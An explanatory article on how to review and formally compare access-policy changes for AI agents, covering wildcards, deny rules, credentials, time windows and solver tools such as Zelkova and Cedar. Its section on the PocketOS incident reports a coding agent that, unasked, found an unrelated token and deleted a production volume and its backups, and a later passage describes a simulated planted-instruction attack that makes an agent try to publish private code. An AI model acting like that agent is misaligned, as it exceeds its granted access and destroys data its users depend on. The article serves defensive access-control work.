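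A merge is safe when the grants differ in only one part. AWS's toolkit for defining cloud systems in code has an option to merge statements automatically. According to AWS's *interface PolicyDocumentProps*, the tool combines two lists of actions only if the rest of both statements is identical, and it applies the same rule to lists of resources. For example, it can merge "read A" and "delete A" into "read and delete A", but it has to keep "read A" and "delete B" separate.

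The toolkit never merges "everything except" lists, because doing so would change what the policy means. With denies, the change can open access:

```
before   allow read on *;  deny read on everything except A;  deny read on everything except B
after    allow read on *;  deny read on everything except A and B
```

Before the merge, each deny blocks the folder that the other one spares, so the agent can read neither. Afterwards it can read both.

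People also merge grants in ordinary language. Someone who writes that an agent should "read and delete reports and temporary files" has combined them before any policy exists. When Vatsa and colleagues had GPT-4 write policies from loose descriptions, the policies were too broad. They then tried descriptions that put the user, method and resource on one line, such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, and GPT-4 wrote a more precise policy in most of the 47 cases.

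### Widening a policy without a new allow rule

Deleting a deny can open access that an old allow rule already covers, as it did with the payroll files earlier. Suppose the report agent's policy had looked like this:

```
before   allow delete on * in staging, production;  deny delete on * in production
after    allow delete on * in staging, production
```

Removing the deny adds 180,000 pairs.

Shrinking a deny works the same way. Vatsa and colleagues describe a musician who wants to publish some songs from online storage. The original policy has an allow rule that lets everyone read every file and a deny rule that blocks everyone from every file, so nobody can read anything. The musician keeps the allow rule and changes the deny rule to cover everything except `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` and `lyrics/A1/*.txt`. This makes those files public, as the musician intended, but a reviewer could easily mistake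 the edited rule for a restriction because it is still a deny.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, so a user who tries to allow one command under a broad deny creates a rule that has no effect. Such rules can sit unused for a long time. If the user later removes the deny to get the command working, every allow rule it was blocking takes effect at once.

Conditions can also widen a policy when someone loosens them:

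```
before   allow delete on * in staging  if older than 30 days and created by report-agent
after    allow delete on * in staging  if older than 30 days
```

Suppose 9,000 of the staging files are more than 30 days old, and the report agent created 40 of those. If the rule keeps the age limit but drops the requirement that the report agent created the file, it allows 8,960 more deletions, even though it is shorter and lists the same method, selector and environment.

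Whether an edit widens or narrows a policy depends on the kind of rule it changes:

| Edit | To an allow rule | To a deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add a method or resource | widens | narrows |
| Remove a method or resource | narrows | widens |
| Add a further condition | narrows | widens |
| Remove a condition | widens | narrows |
| Add a name to an "everything except" list | narrows | widens |

Each entry gives the direction in which the edit can move the policy. The edit has no effect if another rule already decides the same calls, so the reviewer has to compare complete policies instead of single rules. For a fee, administrators can use AWS's policy editor to check whether an edited policy grants any access that the existing version doesn't (AWS, *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*).

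### When nobody knows the names in advance

Designers often have a good reason to use a wildcard. The report agent's temporary files may not have names until the agent creates them, so a policy can't list them in advance. Exact lists can also break legitimate work. Under Sharma and colleagues' exact policy, 21 tasks lost a necessary call. And a narrow policy produces more approval requests, which people may stop reading. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

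But a policy can cover objects whose names aren't known in advance without covering every object. The simplest way is to give those objects their own prefix. If the report agent writes its temporary files to `reports/tmp/`, it needs delete permission only on `reports/tmp/*` in staging, which today matches only the 40 files. This works as long as people don't keep anything valuable in that folder and the agent has no method that moves or renames other files into it.

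The pattern can be even tighter when the unknown part of a name has a fixed length. AWS's service for storing passwords and keys adds six random characters to the name of every secret. AWS recommends matching them with six `?` wildcards, which each match one character. The pattern `another_secret_name-*` would also match other secrets with longer names that begin the same way.

A selector can also rely on an attribute that the agent can't set. If the storage service records each file's creator from the credential that made the call, the policy can allow the agent to delete only the files it created. AWS lets a policy include a variable that the service fills in with the caller's username. In one AWS example, the policy uses a wildcard to allow every database action, but only on the table named after the user. Agents that share a username would all have access to the same table.

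The third option is a cap on the number of objects, such as 50 deletions per run. With delete on `*` in staging, the agent could still choose any of the 12,000 files, so the pair count would stay at 12,000, but the worst run would destroy 50 files instead of all of them. The cap doesn't determine which 50, so it suits cases where losing any 50 would be tolerable. Parkinson and colleagues propose a related limit, a budget that the agent uses up while it holds access beyond a small baseline. The budget would limit that extra access however the agent behaved, though they leave open how well it would work in practice.

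Some AWS services accept only `*` as the resource for certain actions, which rules out a prefix. In that case a cap has to do the work, or the tool's own code has to restrict which objects it will touch. The report agent has no such obstacle, and its request could combine a prefix with a cap:

```
allow delete on reports/tmp/* in staging, at most 50 files per run
```

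## Comparing environments, credentials and time windows

The narrowed grant lets the report agent delete up to 50 files per run from `reports/tmp/` in staging. It doesn't specify which credential the agent will use or how long the permission will last, and limiting it to staging protects production only if the storage service keeps the two separate. A mistake in the credential, the duration or the separation can let the agent do damage that a carefully chosen method and selector were meant to prevent. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations for car rental businesses, had all three problems at once.

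### The PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single request with the command-line program `curl`.

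PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The token also permitted `volumeDelete`, and the volume held production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The request contained an operation, a token and a volume ID but didn't specify an environment, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, but only as text for the model to follow.

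When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, objects that a model's answer to such a question is plausible text, not a record of why it acted. The token's permissions are better established, because Railway confirmed them.

On Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by Monday, 27 April, when Crane announced the recovery, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway also confirmed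 the recovery to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

Railway's own statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, identifies the agent's token as account-scoped, the broadest kind. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do anything, with no way to limit it to one environment. But Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a version from January 2026, already offered project tokens that work in only one environment. The Daily WTF created a project token, the narrowest kind, after the incident and found that it could do anything within its environment. This test doesn't show that the agent's token was limited to one environment, because the agent found a different kind of token.

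Railway's *Public API*, the current documentation, makes it possible to compare the alternatives. For a user with full rights in the account, the tokens reach the following:

| Token | Production domains | Production volumes | Staging volumes | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | yes | yes | yes | all |
| Workspace | yes | yes | yes | those in the workspace |
| Project, production | yes | yes | no | none |
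| Project, staging | no | no | yes | none |

Although Crane was wrong about environments, he was right about operations, because even the narrowest token PocketOS could have used to manage its production domains would also have allowed the deletion of production volumes.

### Environments

For each environment, the reviewer should record which account contains it, which credentials open it, and whether a request has to specify it. The strongest boundary is a separate production account that accepts only its own credentials, so a staging token does not work there. Railway's project tokens provide a boundary that is nearly as strong, because one account can hold both environments but Railway ties each token to one of them. The weakest boundary is an argument such as `env=staging` in a request whose credential opens both environments. A policy checker can require that value, but only in calls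 that pass through it. The PocketOS agent wrote its own request, which would have bypassed a check on any dedicated Railway tool.

Adding production to a grant's list of environments obviously widens the grant. Replacing two environment-specific tokens with one shared token, or connecting the staging application to a production database, perhaps to test it with realistic data, can widen the agent's access just as much without changing the list.

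Storage that spans both environments needs particular care. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* uses "volume instance" for a volume in one specific environment. The operation that changes where a volume appears in the file system acts on an instance, but the delete operation acts on the volume itself. So a reviewer who sees "staging" next to an instance can't assume that deleting the volume would affect only staging. Abdelwahab describes PocketOS's volume only as a production volume, so it isn't clear whether it spanned both environments.

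The simplest test is to use the staging credential to make a harmless request to production, such as listing files, which the service should refuse. The reviewer should also create a throwaway object in production and try to delete it with the staging credential, because a credential that can't read may still be able to delete, as `report_reader` could on 47 database tables.

An automated test has to read the body of the response as well as its status code. When Railway's API refuses an unauthorized request, it still returns HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, and puts the refusal in a list of errors. A script that checked only the status code would wrongly report that the request had been allowed.

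Backups may be inside the same boundary as the data they protect. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and that customers can restore a backup only into the same project and environment. To protect against losing the volume itself, Railway recommends logical dumps, which are exported copies of a database's contents that a customer can keep elsewhere. Railway also had its own offsite disaster backups, but PocketOS didn't control them.

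The reviewer should record who can delete the backups and whether deleting the original deletes them too. The reviewer can test the second point safely by backing up a throwaway volume, deleting the volume and checking whether the backup survives. These findings can change how serious a request looks. For example, if the report agent's credential could also delete production's nightly backups, one run could permanently destroy all 180,000 files in production.

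### Credentials

PocketOS identified its token by purpose, but Railway enforced the rights attached to it. The reviewer should record a credential's purpose and rights, along with who uses it and where they keep it. A new credential widens the agent's effective access if it carries any right that the old one lacked and the agent can use, even if the stated purpose is unchanged.

Railway's API has a harmless query, `me`, that can be used to check a token's scope. It returns the holder's name and email for an account token but fails for a workspace or project token. If PocketOS had tried it on the domain token, the company would have learned that the token covered the whole account. Another query, `projectToken`, returns the project and environment a project token belongs to. On services without such queries, the reviewer can look up the credential's rights with the issuer, then try a harmless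 call outside the credential's stated purpose.

**Shared keys.** A key that two programs share needs the rights of both, so each program also gets the other's rights. Suppose the report agent shares a storage key with a backup job that reads all of production. The storage service will then let the agent read production too, and only the agent's own policy can prevent it. Adding an agent to an existing key can therefore widen the agent's access even though the key itself hasn't changed. Sharing also makes logs harder to interpret. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) examined five incidents involving coding agents or developer credentials and lists missing attribution as one of four kinds of failure, because services couldn't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it worked for.

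People often give an agent all the access they have themselves. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), a guide from Auth0, which sells login and authorization software, describes a support agent meant to issue small goodwill refunds. The only billing permission is `billing:write`, so the agent can also refund a $10,000 order, change a customer's payment method or cancel a subscription. Auth0 suggests storing a limit for the agent, such as $50, and checking each refund against it.

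A limit of that kind may still allow more than the user authorized. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a policy that caps payments at $500, which would let an agent pay $499 even if the user told it to pay $100. The paper criticizes OAuth, the standard that lets people give an application access to their accounts without sharing a password. It argues that OAuth permissions cover a type of operation, such as making payments, rather than the particular payment the task requires.

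With Railway's OAuth login, users choose which workspaces and projects to share, and Railway caps the token at the user's own role. If an application requests administrator rights from a member, it gets only member rights. The reviewer therefore needs to record the requested permission level, the user's role and the selected projects to work out what the token can do.

**Rights to create further credentials.** Some calls return a new credential or create something that carries one. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a call that creates a cloud server. The server might get a role that can only read data for the task, or a much broader identity, and the transaction record could be the same in both cases. A reviewer judging a change that adds such a method has to consider what the agent could do with the broadest credential the method can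 return. On AWS, permission to launch a server is separate from permission to give it a particular role, so a policy can restrict the roles as well as the launch.

Zhu and Wang propose quarantining every new credential until a trusted program has looked up its actual rights and checked them against the task's limits. In tests on event sequences they had prepared, their rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The method depends on the provider supplying complete and authentic information about each credential's rights, and on every new credential passing through quarantine.

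They also point out that refunding a purchase returns the money but doesn't necessarily destroy the credential that came with it. A similar problem can arise when permission expires, since an agent allowed to create tokens for two hours might create one that lasts a year. The reviewer can test this by creating a token with few rights, revoking the credential that created it, and checking whether the new token still works.

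**Tokens in readable files.** An agent's policy can expose a service without mentioning it. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If an agent can read a token and send requests over the network, it can use whatever rights the token has:

```
before   allow read on src/*;             allow run curl
after    allow read on src/*, scripts/*;  allow run curl
```

Access to `scripts/` lets the agent delete production volumes if the folder contains an account token like PocketOS's, even though the change appears to add only another folder of code.

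Static credentials are common in agent tools. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, where 53% used fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in the protocol's configuration files, including 2,117 that were valid.

To find such tokens, the reviewer can run a secret scanner, a program that searches for text resembling keys, on everything the agent will be able to open. The search should include environment variables and saved login sessions, such as the one Railway's command-line program saves on the user's machine after login. The scanner should run under the agent's system account, since another account may be able to read different files.

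*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent, however capable, can't misuse a credential the system never supplies. PocketOS hadn't supplied the domain token for the staging task but had left it where the agent could find it. Withholding a credential prevents misuse only if the agent can't find it elsewhere.

### Time windows

Suppose the report agent's clean-up takes less than two hours, but the requester chooses a 90-day window to avoid asking again. That window is 1,080 times as long as a two-hour one.

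The reviewer should compare when access starts and expires, whether it can renew, and how long it continues after someone revokes it. An earlier start or a later expiry widens the window. Moving a window without lengthening it also adds calls:

```
before   allow delete on reports/tmp/* in staging, 01:00 to 03:00
after    allow delete on reports/tmp/* in staging, 02:00 to 04:00
```

Both windows last two hours, but the second allows deletions between 03:00 and 04:00, which the first does not. The second also leaves out an hour that the first allows, so this is a mixed change.

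Renewal can make an expiry time misleading. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, but if the user consents to long-running access, an application can get a refresh token and exchange it for new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. A chain of 2,160 one-hour tokens would cover the full 90 days. The evaluation should therefore record both when the agent's current token expires and when the agent loses the ability to renew it.

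Short-lived tokens can also take longer to revoke. Deleting one of Railway's ordinary API tokens takes effect immediately. If a user revokes an application's OAuth access, its refresh tokens stop working immediately, but existing access tokens can keep working for up to an hour. Replacing an API token with OAuth could therefore shorten the credential's normal life but delay its revocation.

That leftover hour can also extend an approved window. If the report agent gets a one-hour token just before its two-hour permission ends, it could have access for almost three hours. The issuer can prevent this by making the token expire when the permission does. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for temporary access requires this and sets shorter limits for more powerful rights. In their example, an agent may hold read access to a resource for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20.

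To test a time window, the reviewer can use a saved copy of a test token to make one harmless call just before the window starts and another just after it expires. The service should reject both. The reviewer can then revoke a second, unexpired token and keep trying it until the service rejects it. Some access may remain after the first rejection, because revocation can take time to spread and requests already under way may still finish.

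### Why short access can still do great damage

A shorter window leaves less time for something to go wrong. As a simple illustration, suppose attackers' instructions reach the agent at random, on average once every 90 days. If the rate is constant, the chance that at least one arrives during a window of t hours is

1 − e^(−t/2160)

This gives about 63% for a 90-day window and 0.09% for a two-hour window. The formula is less useful for the agent's own mistakes, which happen while it is working. If the agent does all its work within the two hours, removing idle time from the longer window won't make those mistakes less likely.

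A short time window could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes the token as long-lived. If it had expired once the domain work was finished, the agent could not have used it. But a token with only two hours left would still have allowed the same deletion, which took nine seconds.

For the same reason, multiplying the amount of access by its duration doesn't measure possible damage. Parkinson and colleagues propose this product, which they call authority-time, as a measure of how much extra access an agent holds during a task. They note that their limit on authority-time bounds exposure, not harm. Permission to delete one file for 1,000 hours would score the same as permission to delete 1,000 files for one hour, though at worst the first loses one file and the second loses 1,000.

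The damage from a fast call depends on what it can reach and whether anyone can undo it. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's customers had 48 hours to recover a volume deleted through the dashboard, but a deletion through the API was immediate. A Railway employee had explained this difference to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour recovery period to the API. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour recovery period would have been long enough to stop the deletion.

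A recovery period can't help with leaked data. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding actions whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each one. They simulated an attack in which a planted instruction made a coding agent collect private code and try to publish it. Their limits on temporary access still let the agent have read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. A separate rule stopped the agent from publishing the code. It barred any session that had read both untrusted text and private data from writing to a public repository, even after the session's access to the private data had ended.

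## Computing the difference with a solver

A reviewer can work out by hand what the report agent's one-line request adds, but not the effect of a change to a policy with dozens of overlapping allows and denies. If only existing files matter, a program can check every call against both versions of the policy. Read, list and delete on 192,000 files make only 576,000 calls. Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, checked access rules this way on sets of up to 794,250 combinations.

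Such a list can't include files that nobody has created yet, which a wildcard also covers. An SMT solver can account for them because it works on the rules, not on a list of files. It is a program that takes a logical formula containing variables and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". A formula is satisfiable if some values make it true, and the theories are the solver's built-in rules for text, numbers and other data.)

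### Turning a policy into a formula

Zelkova, a tool that Amazon described in 2018, translates AWS policies into formulas. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, explains the translation, and the same steps work for the report agent.

Each call has a method m, a resource name r and an environment e. A grant becomes a condition on these variables. OR joins the alternatives within one part of the grant, such as read and list, and AND joins the parts. The whole policy then has this form:

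```
(allow 1 OR allow 2 OR ...)  AND NOT  (deny 1 OR deny 2 OR ...)
```

A call that satisfies none of the allows makes the formula false, so default denial needs no rule of its own.

A resource selector becomes a condition on text. `reports/*` becomes "r starts with `reports/`", and a bare `*` adds no condition, since every name matches it. If the parts of a pattern can overlap, Zelkova adds a condition to exclude names that fit only by overlapping them. For example, `abc` starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but it doesn't match `ab*bc` because its one `b` can't count toward both parts. Zelkova uses a regular expression for patterns with a `?` or more than two stars. For `a*b*c*d`, checking only that the name contains `b` and contains `c` wouldn't require the `b` to come first.

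A condition on an optional attribute needs an extra variable that records whether the attribute is present. Backes and colleagues give two nearly identical rules for a message queue, both of which appear to accept messages only from a source called `mytopic`. The second uses an AWS operator, `ForAllValues`, that also treats the condition as met when a request has no source, so anyone can send a message. The solver can find such a request because the extra variable lets it leave the attribute out.

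### The report agent's change

With P as the report agent's current policy, P' as the requested one and D as the new grant of delete on `*`, the formulas are:

```
P     (m = read OR m = list)  AND  r starts with "reports/"  AND  e = staging
D     m = delete  AND  (e = staging OR e = production)
P'    P OR D
```

D has no condition on r because its selector is a bare `*`. To find the added calls, the reviewer gives the solver the formula "allowed by P' and not by P":

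```
P' AND NOT P   =   (P OR D) AND NOT P
               =   D AND NOT P
               =   D
```

In the second line, NOT P has ruled out every call that P allows, which leaves only D. In the third line, NOT P drops out too, because P never allows a delete and so every call in D already satisfies it. The solver now has to find any values that satisfy D, for example:

```
m = delete     r = "payroll/may.csv"     e = production
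```

This is a witness, a concrete call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. One witness proves that the change is an expansion, but it may not be very informative. The solver could just as well return `r = "x"`, since the formula doesn't specify which files exist.

The reviewer can get a more useful witness by adding conditions. For instance, the agent needs only deletions under `reports/tmp/` in staging, so the reviewer can exclude those:

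```
P' AND NOT P AND NOT (m = delete AND r starts with "reports/tmp/" AND e = staging)
```

Any witness to this formula is a call that the request adds and the agent doesn't need.

The reverse query looks for removed calls:

```
P AND NOT P'   =   P AND NOT (P OR D)
               =   P AND NOT P AND NOT D
```

No call can satisfy both P and NOT P, so there is no solution and the change removes nothing. The two answers confirm that the request is a pure expansion.

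The method is more helpful when the edit doesn't look like an expansion, as with the earlier merge of the agent's two grants:

```
before   allow read, list on reports/*;  allow delete on reports/tmp/*   in staging
after    allow read, list, delete on reports/*                           in staging
```

The formula for added calls simplifies to deletions in staging where r starts with `reports/` but not with `reports/tmp/`. A witness is `delete` on `reports/may.csv`, one of the actual reports.

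### What "no solution" proves

If "P' AND NOT P" has no solution, no combination of values for the variables describes a call that P' allows and P refuses. This holds for every possible file name, including names nobody has used yet. Testing can't establish this, because it covers only the calls someone thought to try. But the proof is about two formulas, and it applies to an actual agent only if several other conditions hold.

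The translation has to match what the policy language means. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) proved this for the Cedar language, which AWS's agent gateway uses. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The translation is sound and complete, meaning that if the analysis finds no added call, there is none, and any added call it reports is real. The proofs cover a model of Cedar, while the program that makes the live decisions is written in Rust. Cedar's developers run large numbers of random tests to check that the program behaves like the model.

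The inputs also have to fit the description the analysis uses. For Cedar, this is a schema, a file that lists the types of users, resources and actions, and their attributes. According to the documentation for Cedar's translator, the analysis covers requests and stored data that conform to the schema. The proof doesn't cover requests with a different structure.

The formula needs a variable for anything the change affects. The report agent's narrowed grant allows at most 50 deletions per run. If someone raised that limit to 500, the conditions on m, r and e would be the same in both versions, and the solver would find no difference. The reviewer could add a variable n for the number of deletions already made in the run. The old rule then requires n < 50 and the new one n < 500, so a deletion with n = 50 is a witness.

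Zelkova can also return "unknown", either because it runs out of time or because the policy uses a feature it can't handle. A reviewer should treat a change with that result as unreviewed.

The easiest condition to overlook is that the formula has to include every policy that affects the call. Suppose the report agent's rules are in two documents:

```
document 1   allow delete on *                    unchanged
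document 2   deny delete on * in production       someone removes this rule
```

On its own, document 2 allows nothing before or after the edit, so comparing its two versions gives no solution, even though the agent can now delete 180,000 production files. Combining all the allows and denies from both documents in one formula reveals the change.

Simply combining formulas isn't always correct either. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role, Ace, that needs to read from a storage bucket in another AWS account. The bucket's policy grants access to Ace's account as a whole, and Ace's own policy grants access to the bucket. AWS allows the call, because an account can pass its access on to its roles. But the formula for the bucket's policy is false for Ace, because that policy names only the account. Anyone who required both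 formulas to be true would wrongly conclude that Ace had no access.

Barnett and colleagues solved this by modeling how AWS combines its policies, including how accounts pass on access. Their model matched AWS's own decision engine in all of the roughly 1,500 test cases. The tests also revealed two situations that AWS's public documentation had not covered. In 2025, Amazon ran the tool as an internal service and used it to check proposed changes to organization-wide limits for access that nobody should gain and access that applications would lose.

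### From Margrave to Cedar

Software for comparing policies is older than this use of SMT solvers. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented a tool called Margrave. In one example, a company discovers sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. Margrave lists the requests that now get a different answer, without requiring the company to write down in advance what the policy should guarantee.

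Margrave represents each policy as a decision diagram, which is similar to a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Each question is about one attribute, such as whether the user is a student or whether the action is assigning a grade, and each path ends in a decision. To compare two policies, Margrave merges their diagrams so that each path ends in a pair of decisions, one from each policy.

Fisler and colleagues tried this on a university's grading policy. A careless edit gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave listed eight kinds of request that the policy had not covered before and now permitted. Four of them involved final grades, which teaching assistants weren't supposed to assign or view. The comparison took two milliseconds on the policy of a real conference-management program, which had 50 yes-or-no variables.

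Margrave's variables represent the roles, actions and resources that a policy names, which works when the list of them is fixed. A selector such as `reports/*` needs a variable that can hold any text, so Zelkova uses SMT solvers. It reports whether one AWS policy is more permissive than another, less permissive, equivalent or incomparable. Zelkova solved 99% of one million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds, though some comparisons could in theory take impractically long.

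Backes and colleagues found that small changes to a formula could turn an easy problem into one that a solver never finished. Two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, both failed to determine that every name matching `ab*b*b*b` also matches `a*b*b*b`. Zelkova therefore runs three solvers at once, including one that Amazon built for text patterns, and uses the first answer. The 2018 version could report that a policy was more permissive, but it could not yet return a concrete request showing the difference.

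Zelkova had to handle an existing policy language, whereas Cedar's designers chose their language's features so that a solver could always analyze it. For example, Cedar has no general loops, and its translation uses only kinds of formula that a solver can always decide in principle. Cutler and colleagues write that no earlier authorization language had a sound, complete and decidable translation. In their tests, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

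The example is a to-do list application. One rule lets any user create a list or see the lists they own, and another stops interns from creating lists. A rewrite replaces both with a single rule. The solver finds that an intern called Aaron could see his own lists under the old policy but not under the new one, because the new rule bars interns from both actions. The witness includes the call and the stored data that makes the two policies disagree on it, such as Aaron's membership in the interns' team.

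Cedar's current tools include a function, `check_implies`, that tests whether one set of policies allows only calls that another set allows. Cedar's documentation lists a version that also returns a counterexample, and the command-line program produces counterexamples by default. AWS's open-source comparison tool gives a separate result for each combination of user type, action and resource type, so a reviewer can see, for example, that an edit widened `view` but left `comment` unchanged.

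This matters for agents because AWS's agent gateway uses Cedar. AWS made the gateway's policy checks generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Administrators can describe a rule in plain English, and the service translates it into Cedar. AWS says the service then uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Progent uses a solver for a related purpose, to check an agent's mid-task request for wider access.

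### AWS's check for new access

AWS offers this comparison as a service for its older policy language. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* takes the existing policy, the new policy, and their type, which is either identity (belonging to a user or role) or resource (belonging to an object such as a storage bucket). The result is PASS if the new policy allows no new access and FAIL if it might, so a FAIL does not prove that the new policy adds access.

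The service also returns a message and a list of reasons. Each reason can include a description and the name and position of a statement in the policy. These details help a reviewer find the rule responsible, but the response has no field for a witness or for the number of added calls.

In AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets users start and stop only the servers tagged with their own username. The new policy names the same two actions without that condition. It is shorter, but the check correctly returns FAIL.

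AWS also shows how to run the check on a pull request, which is a proposed change to files in a shared code repository. When a pull request changes a policy, an automated process runs the check and posts any failure as a comment that reviewers can read before they accept the change.

The pull-request example compares the new policy with a reference policy, which sets the most that any policy in the project may allow, rather than with the current policy. This reference policy allows everything except handing certain sensitive roles to an AWS service, so a developer could add permission to delete every database table and still pass the check. To evaluate a permission delta, the team has to supply the current policy, instead of the reference policy, as the existing one. It can then swap the two documents and run the check again to find out whether the change removes any access.

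The service compares two documents of the same type, so a PASS doesn't cover what happens when they combine with other policies. It can return an error instead of a result, for example when it can't process a policy or receives too many requests. An automated process should block the change if that happens.

A second service, CheckAccessNotGranted, takes one policy and a list of forbidden actions. AWS's example forbids turning off or deleting the logs of account activity. The check returns FAIL if the policy grants any action on the list, whether or not the old policy granted it too. The table shows how the two checks would treat edits to an agent's policy if the team has put delete on the forbidden list:

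| Edit | CheckNoNewAccess | CheckAccessNotGranted |
|---|---|---|
| Add read on one new file | FAIL | PASS |
| Add read on every file | FAIL | PASS |
| Add delete on every file | FAIL | FAIL |
| Remove list, but keep an old grant of delete | PASS | FAIL |

The second check suits access that an agent should never have. It can't replace the first, because it misses any new access that nobody thought to forbid.

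Neither check distinguishes the first two rows of the table, though one edit adds a single file and the other adds all of them. A witness might not either, since the solver could return the same file for both edits. If a team blocked every FAIL, it would block the report agent's 40 necessary deletions along with the 192,000 in the original request. An approver needs to know what a change adds and how much.

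### Counting the added calls

Quacky, a research tool for AWS policies, counts the requests that a policy permits by counting the solutions to a formula instead of only checking whether one exists. When Vatsa and colleagues compared GPT-4's policies with the originals, they described how to apply this to a pair of policies by counting the solutions to "P' AND NOT P" and "P AND NOT P'" separately.

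A wildcard matches infinitely many names, so the count needs a limit on length. Suppose names can have up to 100 characters, chosen from the 95 printable characters in ASCII, the basic English character set. A selector that fixes the first k characters and ends in a star then matches

1 + 95 + 95² + … + 95^(100−k)

names. For the report agent's deletions in staging, this gives:

| Selector | Possible names | Files today |
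|---|---|---|
| An exact list of the 40 temporary files | 40 | 40 |
| `reports/tmp/*` | about 1.1 × 10¹⁷⁴ | 40 |
| `reports/*` | about 9.0 × 10¹⁸¹ | 400 |
| `*` | about 6.0 × 10¹⁹⁷ | 12,000 |

The first two selectors match the same files today, but only the second will match new ones. The count of possible names makes that difference obvious. But the count is a poor measure of the damage the agent could do now, because it depends mostly on how many characters the selector fixes. Each extra fixed character divides the count by about 95, whether or not it excludes any real files.

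Ranking requests by the number of possible names can put them in the wrong order. A grant on `zz*` covers more than 10¹⁹³ possible names even if no file starts with `zz`, while a grant on `payroll/may.csv` covers one name, which may belong to the most sensitive file in the company. A reviewer should also run the selector against the inventory and count the files it matches. That count gives the grant's current reach, and the number of possible names shows whether the reach can grow as people add files.

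### Describing the added calls as patterns

Even an accurate count doesn't identify the files. Vatsa and colleagues found that having a language model read both policies and describe the difference was unreliable. They gave several reasoning models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The models predicted the right decision for 59.1% to 67.9% of requests, compared with about 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, since those tested included Grok 3, which is now old.

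Their own tool, PolicySummarizer, uses a language model only to make an exact answer easier to read. To compare two policies, it works as follows:

1. It builds the formulas for added and removed calls and handles each one separately.
2. It turns the formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads text one character at a time and accepts exactly the calls that satisfy the formula.
3. It keeps the resource names and converts the automaton into a regular expression that matches the same names. This pattern is exact but often very long.
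4. A language model rewrites the pattern in a shorter form.
5. The tool counts the names that both patterns match and divides by the number that at least one of them matches. If this similarity score is below a threshold chosen by the user, the tool discards the short pattern and returns the exact one.

The musician's policy from earlier, which denies everything except some songs and lyrics, shows why the fourth step is useful. The exact pattern for the files it makes public is more than 4,000 characters long, but the language model reduced it to two short patterns, one for the songs and one for the lyrics. The similarity score was 1.0, so the short patterns match the same files as the exact one within the length limit.

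Giving the language model a list of witnesses works much worse. Vatsa and colleagues used a solver to produce 1,000 allowed requests for each of 41 AWS policies. The patterns the language model inferred from these requests had an average similarity score of 0.322, compared with 0.889 when the 1,000 examples were drawn from the exact pattern instead.

To test policy comparison, they paired original policies from AWS user forums with altered versions, which made 546 pairs:

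| Altered version compared with the original | Pairs |
|---|---|
| More permissive | 302 |
| Less permissive | 48 |
| Incomparable | 44 |
| Equal | 126 |
| Timed out | 26 |

The researchers generated the alterations, so these figures don't show how often real edits widen a policy. The 26 timeouts show that a solver sometimes returns no answer.

The short patterns had an average similarity score of 0.967 for removed calls but 0.894 for added calls, which matter more for security. Of the 346 pairs with added calls, the short pattern was an exact match in 298 and scored zero in 25. In six others, the language model didn't produce a valid pattern. A threshold catches the failures, but the approver then gets the long pattern. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers ran the language model five times on each problem and kept the best result. Still, in a small user study, people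 reviewed policy changes more accurately with these summaries than with the raw policies.

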